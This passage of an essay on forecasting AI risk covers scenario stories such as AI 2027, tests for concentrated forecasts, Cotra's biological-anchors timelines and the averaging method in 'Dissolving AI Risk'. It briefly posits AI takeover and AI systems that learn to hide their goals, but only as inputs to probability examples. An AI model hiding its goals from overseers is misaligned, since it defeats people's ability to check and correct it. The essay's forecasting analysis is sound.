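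A person can have good reason to expect a result without knowing how it will come about. Anyone can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting a single move, and the beginner would still be likely to lose if the grandmaster passed up one particular attack. But this confidence comes from thousands of earlier games. There is no similar record of advanced AI systems competing with humanity, so a person who predicts a takeover has to support the prediction in another way. A detailed scenario can show that at least one route to a takeover seems possible, but it can't show how likely a takeover is across all routes.

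When critics refute a story, a forecaster can't always reply that some other route will work. If every story that believers propose fails at the same step, that is evidence against the cluster, especially if they have tried hard to find a way around it. A forecaster can make such tests fairer by stating in advance which features the stories share. For *AI 2027*, these might be that AI greatly accelerates AI research, that its developers can't reliably control its goals, and that competition stops them from slowing down. The company names and the cause of death could be wrong without affecting any of these claims.

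### Stories that end well

The same standards apply to optimistic stories. An optimist may argue that workers will move to new jobs after AI automates their old ones, as they did after earlier technological changes. The AI Futures Project's scenario scrutiny raises the question of what will stop AI from doing the new jobs too. The optimist might answer that people will prefer human teachers and nurses, but would then have to consider whether there could be enough of these jobs. Even if that answer fails, mass unemployment doesn't necessarily follow, because governments might share the profits from AI or restrict its use.

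Lifland says that in the slowdown ending, the company gets only a few extra months, can't be confident that its new safety methods work, and is lucky that they do. The team tried for some time to write a good ending that would still work if alignment took longer, but couldn't make one seem realistic because it would have required governments to cooperate more than the writers thought plausible.

This is some evidence that a safe outcome would be difficult after the first part of *AI 2027*, because the writers had studied the problem closely and the attempts failed for the same reason. But we can infer little from it about futures that begin differently. Progress might stall, alignment might be easier than the team expects, or governments might agree to stop long before the race becomes this intense. A pessimist who dismisses these possibilities because the slowdown ending relies on luck makes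 the same mistake as an optimist who dismisses takeover risk because the biological weapon seems far-fetched.

The team included two endings partly because it worried that a single ending would make the team look too certain. Readers could still assume that these are the only possible outcomes, or that they are equally likely, though the team considered the race ending more likely. Both endings also assume extremely rapid progress in 2027. A reader estimating the overall risk from them also has to account for futures in which that progress comes much later or not at all.

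## Testing whether a forecast rests on a few cases

A forecast that lists many cases can depend on one or two of them as heavily as a forecast built on a single detailed story depends on that story, but the dependence is harder to see. A few clusters may hold most of the probability. A few may account for most of the result, such as the risk of catastrophe, even if they are unlikely. Or every cluster may depend on one assumption that isn't on the list. These are three kinds of *concentration*, and a forecast can have any one of them without the others.

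Suppose a forecaster divides the future of AI into four clusters.

| Cluster | Probability | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution (percentage points) | Share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 50% | 1% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Slow progress | 30% | 5% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Fast progress, no arms race | 15% | 30% | 4.5 | 41% |
| Fast progress, arms race | 5% | 90% | 4.5 | 41% |

The total risk is 11%. The two fast clusters account for a fifth of the probability but 82% of the risk. Someone who studied only the most likely cluster would cover half of the probability but less than 5% of the risk.

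The *effective number of cases* measures how concentrated a set of shares is:

effective number = 1 ÷ (the sum of the squared shares)

The effective number of cases is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. Four cases with 25% each give 1 ÷ (4 × 0.0625), or 4. If one case has all the probability, the effective number is 1. For the probabilities in the table, the squares are 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.365, so the effective number is 2.7. Economists use the same sum of squares, with market shares instead of probabilities, to measure how far a few companies dominate a market.

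The effective number calculated from shares of the risk is almost the same, 2.8, even though different clusters dominate. It measures how unevenly a total is divided, but not which case has the largest share. Squaring the shares also means that small cases have little effect on the sum. For example, the arms-race cluster adds only 0.0025 to the first sum, although it accounts for 41% of the risk.

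Testing only the nodes in a forecast will miss an assumption that affects several nodes but is not one of them, so shared assumptions have to be tested too. In the earlier example with three nodes, a race among developers, which was not itself a node, made fast progress, failed alignment and failed institutions all more likely. If the three were independent, the eight possible outcomes would be equally likely and the effective number would be 8. With the race as a common cause, it is 3.6. Lowering the probability of a race from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the chance that all three events happen from 36.5% to 14.7%.

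The low effective number is a clue here, but a forecast can also depend on a single question when its effective number is high. Suppose five clusters each have a 20% probability and a 20% risk of catastrophe, so the effective number is 5 for both probability and risk. The forecaster might have calculated all five risks by assuming a 50% chance that AI systems learn to hide their goals, with a 40% risk of catastrophe if they do and none if they don't. Finding out whether they do would then move the whole forecast from 20% to either 40% or zero.

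### Four tests

A forecaster can check for all three kinds of concentration in four steps:

1. List each cluster's contribution to the result.
2. Remove each cluster in turn, scale the others back up to 100% (known as *renormalizing*), and recalculate the result.
3. Change each assumption that several clusters share, and recalculate everything that depends on it.
4. Merge cases that differ only in name, and repeat the other steps.

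For the second step, the new risk is the total minus the cluster's contribution, divided by one minus its probability. In the example, the results are:

| Cluster removed | Risk of catastrophe in the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Progress stalls | 21% |
| Slow progress | 13.6% |
| Fast progress, no arms race | 7.6% |
| Fast progress, arms race | 6.8% |

Each figure is the probability the forecaster would give after learning that one cluster was impossible. Removing the safest cluster changes the forecast most, even though that cluster supplies almost none of the risk. So the 11% depends heavily on the chance that progress stalls, which a list of each cluster's contribution to the risk would not show on its own.

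Removing a cluster is a drastic change, so it also helps to try smaller ones. If the arms-race cluster had a probability of 10% instead of 5%, and the others shrank in proportion, the total risk would rise from 11% to 15%. Few people can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance for an event like this, so the forecaster should probably not defend the 11% very firmly.

The third step works only if the forecaster also updates the estimates that depend on the changed assumption. Lowering the probability of a race while leaving the estimates for alignment and institutions unchanged would miss most of the effect. The forecaster also has to choose a range for each assumption, and a range that is too narrow will make the forecast seem less sensitive to that assumption than it is.

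### Splitting and merging cases

A forecaster can raise the effective number just by splitting a cluster. Dividing "progress stalls" into two equally likely cases, one where chips run short and one where ideas do, raises the number from 2.7 to 4.2, even though nothing about the future has changed. The number is therefore meaningless without knowing how the outcomes were divided, and it can be used to compare two forecasts only if they use the same cases.

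Splitting a cluster can also make the removal test misleading. Suppose the forecaster splits the arms-race cluster into a race that the United States leads and one that China leads, with 2.5% each. Removing either one lowers the total risk only to 9%, so neither looks very important. Removing both lowers it to 6.8%, as before. The forecaster should therefore also remove cases as a group when they share a cause.

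Two cases differ only in name if they carry the same risk, call for the same action, and would gain or lose probability together whatever the forecaster learned. The two arms races might count as one case for someone who cares only about the total risk, but not for a diplomat. Merging too much can also hide differences in risk. If the forecaster merged both fast clusters into one with a 20% probability and a 45% risk, the total would still be 11%, but the forecast would no longer show that an arms race is three times as dangerous as fast progress without one.

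Some findings don't depend on how finely the forecaster divides the cases. The fast futures together account for 82% of the risk whether they are split into two cases or twenty. In the three-node example, lowering the chance of a race has the same effect on the final result whether the forecaster lists eight outcomes or a hundred. The third test is therefore the hardest to distort by redrawing the cases, provided the forecaster has thought of the right assumption.

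### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's forecast of *transformative AI* suits these tests because she spread her probability over several very different cases. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for instance by making the economy grow ten times faster. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimates how much computation training such a system would take with 2020 methods, then asks when somebody could afford it. She measures computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

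Nobody knew how much computation would be enough, so she used six hypotheses based on comparisons with biology. The lifetime hypothesis starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and age 32. The evolution hypothesis uses all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Three neural network hypotheses assume a system somewhat larger than the brain and use trends in machine learning to estimate how much training it would need. They differ in how long the system has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well: up to about 17 minutes, 12 days or 32 years. The genome hypothesis assumes a system with as many adjustable numbers, or parameters, as the human genome has bytes.

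Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the weights and the median estimates as follows.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Median training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 10³² |
| Genome | 10% | 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ |
| More than any of these | 10% | none given |

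The effective number of cases is 5.4 out of 7, so the probability is well spread. Merging the three neural network hypotheses, which use the same reasoning and hold 65% of the weight, would reduce it to 2.2. Merging them makes sense to someone who doubts that the brain is any guide to AI, because that doubt applies equally to all three. They are better kept separate when estimating a date, because the long-horizon version needs 100,000 times as much computation as the short one.

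David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, preferred to combine several of the hypotheses into a single framework with two levels of training. One level trains a single network, much as an animal learns while it matures. The other searches for a good design, much as evolution does. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* includes a reply that Cotra's weights are probabilities for different forms the first achievable system might take. This is a fair defense of averaging, but it works best if the true answer is close to one of the hypotheses. If the answer combines learning and evolution, the cases are points along a scale, and the weights reflect where the forecaster placed those points more than they reflect distinct possibilities.

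### Which hypotheses drove the early dates

The model gave a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The lifetime hypothesis matters much more to the 2030 figure than to the 2050 one. It has a weight of 5%, so it can supply at most 5 of the 8 percentage points for 2030. The rest must come from the low ends of the other estimates, probably mainly the short-horizon one. Removing the lifetime hypothesis could therefore cut the 2030 probability from 8% to as little as 3%, but would cut the 2050 probability from 47% to no lower than 44%.

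Cotra ran similar checks herself and discussed them in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. She tried giving every hypothesis equal weight, which more than triples the weight of the lifetime hypothesis, and separately tried keeping only the three neural network hypotheses. The median date hardly changed in either case. But when Filan asked about early dates, she agreed that equal weights gave quite different probabilities for the next five and ten years.

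Another of her judgments mainly affected the early dates. She reasoned that if $1 million worth of computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, roughly the amount used to train a leading game-playing system in 2019, and partly discounted amounts up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime hypothesis, about 10% under the short-horizon hypothesis, and less than 5% under any other. People who expected transformative AI within about five years complained that she was ruling out their view in advance, and she admitted that she was, though not completely.

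### What happened to the forecast

In 2020 Cotra put the probability of transformative AI at about 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, raised the 2036 figure to 35% and gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons included surprisingly fast progress, a better chance that short-horizon training would be enough, and a lower bar for what counts as transformative. Because the bar changed, the two sets of forecasts are not for quite the same event.

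Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, argues that the choice of hypothesis had little to do with the error. Keeping only the most plausible hypothesis barely changes the model's estimates, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. The main mistake was underestimating the growth of *effective computation*, which is the computation available multiplied by the efficiency with which researchers use it. By this account, Cotra's model had it growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. Most of the gap came from efficiency, which tripled each year instead of rising by 30%.

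Cotra had said she spent less time on efficiency than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. She chose a slower rate because she thought researchers could work directly on a simple benchmark but not on a transformative system that nobody had built. Later research found that efficiency improves fastest on hard tasks, where easy gains remain.

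A rough calculation shows how much this matters compared with the other assumptions. Training the language model GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP. If effective computation grew by a factor of 3.6 each year after that, it would reach the medium-horizon median after 21 years. The table shows how various changes would move that date.

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| The brain performs ten times as much computation as Cotra estimated | 3.6 years later |
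| The long-horizon median is right | 4.5 years later |
| Training data must grow in proportion to the number of parameters | 1.2 years later |
| Effective computation grows 10.7 times a year | 9.5 years earlier |

The third row reflects a finding from 2022. According to a comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's report assumed that data requirements grow more slowly than the number of parameters. That assumption turned out to be wrong and affected four of the six hypotheses, but correcting it makes little difference to the date. This calculation assumes that the old and new rules for data requirements agree for a model the size of GPT-3. A forecast can hold despite an error in a shared assumption if the result isn't sensitive to it, so a forecaster has to vary the assumptions as well as list them.

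Cotra told Filan that the brain's computing power was the most important number, which was reasonable, since a hundredfold error in it would move the date by about seven years. But a change in the growth rate shifts the date under every hypothesis. If growth is 10.7 times a year, the wait for the lifetime median falls from 9 years to 5, and the wait for the evolution median falls from 32 years to 17. Cotra's median was later than these figures suggest, largely because her model has growth slowing after 2025.

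According to Cotra, nearly all the criticism she received was about the weights. Critics argued over whether AI would need as much computation as a lifetime or as much as evolution, but the largest error came from a number used in every case. However, Astral Codex Ten credits the blogger Nostalgebraist with noticing that the model might depend on one or two doubtful numbers, and the researcher Marius Hobbhahn with guessing that efficiency would improve faster than Cotra expected. Hobbhahn also objected that the model used single values for such numbers instead of ranges.

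Ranges would have helped only if they were wide enough. Cotra also published conservative and aggressive versions of her forecast, and *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares them with her best guess.

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

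Cotra's report was open about its uncertainty, showing that changing many assumptions together moved the median by 50 years. But even the aggressive version's date was probably too late. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that allows for AI speeding up its own development, and it originally gave 2043. In 2025 John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. That result fits current opinion about when very capable AI will arrive, but transformative AI in Cotra's sense does not exist yet, so it is too early to say whether 2030 is right.

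Davidson's model had inherited the same low estimate of efficiency. A reader of *Draft report on AI timelines* suggested that everyone should build their forecasts on variations of Cotra's model instead of averaging it with other methods. The model's structure has held up fairly well, but if everyone had followed this advice, their forecasts would have agreed with one another and all included the low efficiency estimate.

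All the hypotheses also assume that no outside event halts AI research. A reader of the 2022 update pointed out that if regulation delayed progress by 20 years, every forecast made on that assumption would look bad in hindsight. Reweighting the hypotheses can't account for such a delay, because none of them includes one.

### When concentration is a fault

None of these tests can show that a concentrated forecast is wrong. Strong evidence should concentrate a forecast, and spreading probability evenly over every case despite such evidence is also a mistake.

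Forecasters distinguish *calibration* from *sharpness*. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events they call 90% likely happen 90% of the time. A forecast is sharper the closer its probabilities are to 0% or 100%. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. One forecaster says 30% every day. Another says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps someone decide which days to take an umbrella.

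The danger of a sharp forecast is surprise. The *logarithmic score* measures this by looking only at the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

penalty = −log₂(probability given to what happened)

The logarithmic score gives a penalty of 1 point when an event forecast at 50% happens, and each halving of the probability adds another point. The penalty is 2 points for a 25% forecast, 6.6 for a 1% forecast, and infinite for a forecast of zero. The Brier score penalizes extreme mistakes much less. If an event happens after forecasts of 1% and 0.1%, the Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.998, while the logarithmic penalties are 6.6 and 10. The logarithmic score is therefore the better test of someone who has dismissed a case as nearly impossible. It also gives forecasters a strong reason to leave some probability for the catch-all.

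Even so, spreading the probability as widely as possible does not always give the best score. Suppose two forecasters consider the same four cases. The first gives one case 97% and the others 1% each, and the second gives each case 25%. The second always loses 2 points, while the first loses 0.04 points if the favored case happens and 6.6 if it doesn't. On average, the first does better if the favored case happens more than about 70% of the time. A badly overconfident forecaster can therefore beat one who claims to know nothing, though if the favored case happens 75% of the time, a forecaster who gives it 75% would beat them both.

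### The Mathematical Olympiad

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of such a surprise from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, including several about AI.

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary school students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The table shows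 the probability each group gave the actual outcome and the logarithmic penalty calculated from it.

| Result | Superforecasters | Penalty | Experts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| MATH | 9.3% | 3.4 | 21.4% | 2.2 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 3.8 | 25% | 2.0 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 2.3 | 43.5% | 1.2 |

The effective number of cases would barely have differed between the two Olympiad forecasts. With two possible answers, it is 1.05 for the superforecasters and 1.19 for the experts. But the experts scored nearly 2 points better because they had given almost four times the probability to the outcome that occurred.

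If the four results were independent, the experts' forecasts would have given the whole set 65 times the probability that the superforecasters' did. That ratio overstates the experts' advantage because all four results depended on how quickly language models improved. Someone who underestimated that pace would have been wrong about all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

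They also don't show that experts are generally better forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The experts' optimism made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Accuracy on the 38 questions also didn't correlate with any particular view of existential risk, so the Olympiad result is poor evidence about who is right about that risk.

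### Sudden revisions and narrow plans

A concentrated forecast may also have to change abruptly. In the three-node example, news about the race would move the forecast from 36.5% to either 73% or 0.1%. Such a jump is fine if the forecaster expected it, but publishing only the 36.5% can mislead readers into thinking it is a settled opinion that will change slowly.

Consistent forecasters can't know which way their next revision will go, because today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow. An estimate of 15% should therefore have at most a 43% chance of ever reaching 35%, since a 43% chance of 35% and a 57% chance of 0% average about 15%. Cotra's change from 15% to 35% for 2036 is well within the revisions a sensible forecaster might make. A forecaster who made such jumps on most questions, always upward, would be starting too low.

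Concentration can do the most harm when people have to make plans. Suppose a government facing the four clusters can afford only one of two measures. The first would halve the risk in the arms-race cluster and no other, lowering the total risk by 2.25 percentage points. The second would cut the risk in every cluster by a quarter, lowering the total by 2.75 points. The second is better, but only if the arms-race cluster has a probability below about 7%. The forecaster's estimate is 5%, so a small increase in it would reverse the choice. The government might reasonably prefer the second measure even at 8%, because it would be only slightly worse at that probability and much better if the arms race turns out to be unlikely.

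Cotra's forecast had a similar role at Open Philanthropy, where she worked. She told Filan that the most important question for the foundation's decisions was whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If it did, the foundation could fund work aimed at particular institutions and kinds of AI system. If nothing was likely for 30 years, slower efforts, such as working with high school students, would become more attractive. This choice depended on the early dates in her forecast, which her checks had shown to be more sensitive to the weights than the median was.

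## Averaging over low-risk and high-risk worlds

A forecaster who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% may think the risk is about 10% whatever else turns out to be true, or may be averaging over many worlds where catastrophe is very unlikely and a few where it is almost certain. In *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), Bates argued that the second description is more accurate, and that accounting for this lowers the best estimate of the risk to about 1.6%. Open Philanthropy gave the essay a $25,000 prize in a 2023 contest, but noted that its judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. The 1.6% is hard to defend because, depending on how one averages, the same simulation also gives 9.6% and the survey behind it gives 17.3%.

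### The Fermi paradox

The method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The galaxy has so many stars that other civilizations ought to be common, yet nobody has seen any sign of one. This is the *Fermi paradox*. People often estimate the number of detectable civilizations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets where life arises, and how long a civilization stays detectable. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord object to using a single best guess for each factor, because some of the factors are uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

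"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the problem with an invented case. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilization arises around any one star, and each factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the chance per star is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilizations. If the chance per star were known to be exactly one in a billion, the chance of an empty galaxy would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make civilizations extremely rare.

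Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor in the Drake equation at random from its published estimates, many times over. The average result was 53 million civilizations, but there was a 30% chance that the expected number was below one. When they used their own judgments of the scientific uncertainty instead, the average was 27 million and that chance rose to 52%. We should therefore not be very surprised to find no sign of other civilizations.

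Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) explains this with a coin flip. Suppose God flipped a coin and made 10 billion alien civilizations if it came up heads, and none if it came up tails. The average is 5 billion, a number that neither result produces. Someone who expected 5 billion and saw none would think they had found a paradox, even though there was a 50% chance of seeing none.

### 5,000 simulated forecasts

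Bates, whose background is in health economics, applied the same method to a version of Carlsmith's premises. He dropped the premise that powerful AI is possible, because the contest asked about the risk once AGI exists, and kept the other five. To exclude catastrophes that people cause on purpose, he added a sixth premise, that people will not give the system a task that leads to extinction.

He recruited respondents through a post called *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey* on three websites where people discuss AI risk. Forty-two people answered, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. One reader of the post gave 70% for a question about losing control but disliked its wording. The reader thought a sufficiently capable misaligned system would very probably disempower humanity, but expected the first AGI to be less capable than that.

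For each simulated forecast, Bates separately picked a random respondent's answer to each of the six questions, then multiplied the six answers. Bates ran 5,000 of these simulations and treated each as a world humanity might be living in. In about half of them the risk of catastrophe was below 3%. In 7.6% it was above 35%, and in about 5% it was 50% or more.

The ordinary mean of the 5,000 risks is about 9.6%. The headline figure of 1.6% is a different average, the *geometric mean of the odds*. To calculate it, one converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies all n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. When most probabilities are small, this average is much more sensitive than the ordinary mean to the smallest ones.

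Bates explains the low result by saying that a low answer reduces the product by more than high answers can make up for. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%. This is right about a typical simulated world, but the average over all the worlds need not be low, because the rare worlds where every answer is high have risks many times larger than the typical one.

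### A probability of a probability

Critics objected that a forecaster who is unsure which probability is right still has a single probability overall. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that a candidate's chance of winning is 70%, and a 60% chance that it is 45%, should give the candidate a 55% chance, which is the ordinary mean weighted by how likely each case is.

The simulation's results contradict the headline risk of 1.6%. The worlds with more than a 35% risk make up 7.6% of the total, so they contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or 2.7 percentage points, to the average risk. Out of 1,000 worlds drawn from the simulation, these 76 alone should produce about 27 catastrophes, whereas a 1.6% risk would mean only 16 in all 1,000. The half of the worlds with a risk below 3% contribute at most 1.5 points of the 9.6% average, so most of it comes from the more dangerous half.

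Another critic used a bet to show how the wrong average can mislead. One coin is fair, and a second is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or one that lands heads 98% of the time. You win $80 if both land heads and otherwise lose $20. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives a chance of about 9%, which makes the same bet look like an average loss of $11.

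How much the essay disagreed with the foundation that first announced the contest also depended on the choice of average. The foundation's own estimate was 15%, and it had given 3% as an example of a figure that would change its plans. An answer of 1.6% gave the foundation reason to reconsider its plans, while 9.6% was much closer to its own estimate. Bates replied that both averages were defensible, that he only weakly preferred the geometric one, and that the full distribution mattered more than any summary of it. The last point is reasonable, but the contest had asked for a probability, and the two averages aren't equally good for that purpose.

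### Pooling people is a different problem

The geometric mean is still useful for combining several people's forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. The ordinary mean is 5.05%. If the second forecaster had said 0.01%, the ordinary mean would only fall to 5.005%, though the tenfold drop may mean that this person knows something important. The geometric mean of the odds would fall from about 1% to 0.3%.

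The geometric mean of the odds has also performed well in tests. In 2014 Satopää and colleagues compared several methods on the answers of about 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions, and it beat both the ordinary mean and the median. In a test on about 850 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with more weight given to recent forecasts, its Brier score was 0.116 and the ordinary mean's was 0.122 (lower is better). Without the extra weight the scores were 0.130 and 0.138, so giving recent forecasts more weight improved the scores more than switching from the ordinary mean to the geometric mean of the odds.

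A theoretical argument also favors the geometric mean. Suppose all the forecasters agree that a piece of news doubles the odds of an event. With the geometric mean, combining their forecasts and then doubling the odds gives the same answer as doubling each forecaster's odds and then combining them. The ordinary mean generally gives two different answers.

But the geometric mean can break a more basic rule, that probabilities should add up to 100% when exactly one of the events must happen. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three such events. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of the odds gives each event 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. The ordinary mean gives each a third. The essay recommends the ordinary mean when one of several experts or models is roughly right and nobody knows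 which. It also notes that neither mean works when experts have separate evidence. For example, if two people both start at 50%, and each independently finds evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%, someone who knows both pieces of evidence should be at 10%.

A card game shows that no formula can reliably combine forecasts from their probabilities alone. Three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players each look at their own card and say that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Any average of their answers is 50%. But a player holding the king would have said 0%, so the third player must have it and is certain to win.

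Pooling forecasts means working out what several people know about the one world they all live in, whereas averaging over possible worlds only requires adding up each world's contribution to the total risk. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of an international race, the total was 14%. The geometric mean of the odds, weighted the same way, would give 8.7%, which is wrong for those inputs.

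People who disagree about pooling largely accept this. The researcher who most prominently recommended the geometric mean of the odds as a default uses the ordinary mean when models have mutually exclusive assumptions. Toby Ord, who co-wrote the Fermi paper, was among those who objected to the default. An example from that discussion compares a certain prize worth 10 with a gamble that pays 500, which one expert gives a 10% chance and another 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 with the ordinary mean and about 5 with the geometric mean. If the second expert's estimate were a million times lower, the geometric mean would make the gamble nearly worthless even for a much larger prize, although the first expert still sees a 10% chance and may be right.

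Bates's 5,000 forecasts don't clearly fit either problem. If they are possible worlds, the ordinary mean is the right one. Treating them as opinions to pool is odd, because nobody holds them and the 42 people who supplied their own opinions could be pooled directly.

The geometric mean also gives a few extreme answers a lot of influence. A single answer of 0% would have made the headline figure zero, so Bates changed 0% answers to 1% and 100% answers to 99%. When a reader asked about outliers, he dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, which raised the headline figure from 1.6% to about 7%.

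### Why spread alone doesn't lower the risk

In reply to a critic, Bates used a smaller model with two questions. Each answer is equally likely to be 3% or 33%, so each averages 18%. The table shows the risk in each of the four possible worlds.

| | First answer is 3% | First answer is 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Second answer is 3% | 0.09% | 0.99% |
| Second answer is 33% | 0.99% | 10.89% |

In three of the four worlds the risk is below 1%, as Bates says. But the average over the four is 3.24%, the same answer a forecaster would get by ignoring the uncertainty and multiplying the two averages (18% × 18%). The one dangerous world accounts for 84% of the total risk.

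This holds for any number of questions. If X and Y are the answers to two questions, and the simulation draws them independently, then

average of (X × Y) = average of X × average of Y

Widening the range of answers to a question without changing their average makes low-risk worlds safer and high-risk worlds more dangerous, but leaves the total risk unchanged.

One reader pointed out that the ordinary mean of the simulation should therefore equal the product of the six average answers. Bates multiplied them and got 9.74%, compared with 9.65% from the simulation. He attributed the gap to missing answers in the survey. Finding the mean didn't require a simulation, but the 5,000 simulated forecasts also showed how the risk was spread.

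The whole drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from how Bates averaged, though the essay presents it as an effect of the simulation. The 18.7% is also a product of six averages, each a geometric mean of the odds. The answers to single questions were mostly high, and for high probabilities this kind of average leans toward the answers closest to 100%, which makes the 18.7% about twice the 9.74% from ordinary means. After multiplication most of the results are low, so the same kind of average leans toward those closest to zero.

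Spread mattered for the aliens because the question was whether the galaxy had any civilizations at all. In the invented galaxy, the average number of civilizations is 100 whether or not the nine factors are uncertain. The uncertainty changes only the chance that there are none, because all 100 billion stars share the same unknown factors. If the factors are low, a civilization is unlikely around every star. For a single star, the chance of a civilization is one in a billion either way. The risk of an AI catastrophe is like the chance for a single star, since humanity has one future and the forecast is the probability that a catastrophe happens in it.

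### What happens when the answers are mixed

Real answers to the six questions are unlikely to be independent. Bates listed this among the essay's main weaknesses and called the method very brittle when the answers are correlated. A critic gave an extreme example in which one forecaster gives 10% to each of six steps, for a total risk of one in a million, and another gives 99% to each, for a total of 94%. Someone who trusts them equally should put the risk at 47%. But if a simulation draws each step from either forecaster at random, the average answer to each step is 54.5%, and the average total risk is only 2.6%.

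Nearly all the simulated forecasts in this example are opinions that neither person holds. There are 64 ways to choose a forecaster for each of six steps, and only two of them use the same forecaster throughout. The other 62 combine answers from somebody who expects disaster with answers from somebody who thinks each step is almost impossible. With 42 respondents, the chance that a simulated forecast takes all six answers from one person is about one in 130 million.

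Bates first defended his assumption with a table of correlations between the answers. He found more correlation than chance would produce, but thought it was too weak to change the results much. Weak correlations can add up, however, because six questions make fifteen pairs. For two questions the full formula is

average of (X × Y) = average of X × average of Y + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is positive when people who give a high answer to one question tend to give a high answer to the other. In the model with answers of 3% and 33%, if the same people give the high answer to both questions, half the forecasts are 0.09% and half are 10.89%. The average forecast is then 5.5%, up from 3.2%, though the answers to each question haven't changed.

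Another reader suggested a more direct test, multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing the results with the simulation. Bates did this and reported both averages.

| | Answers mixed at random | Each respondent's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Random mixing had nearly halved the ordinary mean. Missing answers may explain some of the gap, but the 9.74% check suggests their effect is small. Bates thought an error of this size was acceptable in a forecast already uncertain by a factor of ten or more. But the essay's main claim was that other people's estimates were too high by nearly that factor, and about half of the supposed correction to the ordinary mean came from shuffling the answers.

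The reader who proposed the test also asked whether the correlations were worth keeping. They might reflect how the world works, since an AI that is harder to align than expected may also be harder to contain. Or they might reflect temperament, with some people giving gloomy answers to everything. Even then, discarding the correlations completely is hard to justify. Suppose someone trusts the two forecasters in the critic's example equally, and the first step then happens. The forecaster who gave it 99% now deserves about ten times as much trust as the one who gave it 10%, so the estimate for the second step should rise from 54.5% to 91%. Updating this way through all six steps gives a total of 47%, the same as averaging the two forecasters' totals. With random mixing, nobody learns whom to trust as the steps happen, which is the failure to update that Yudkowsky described.

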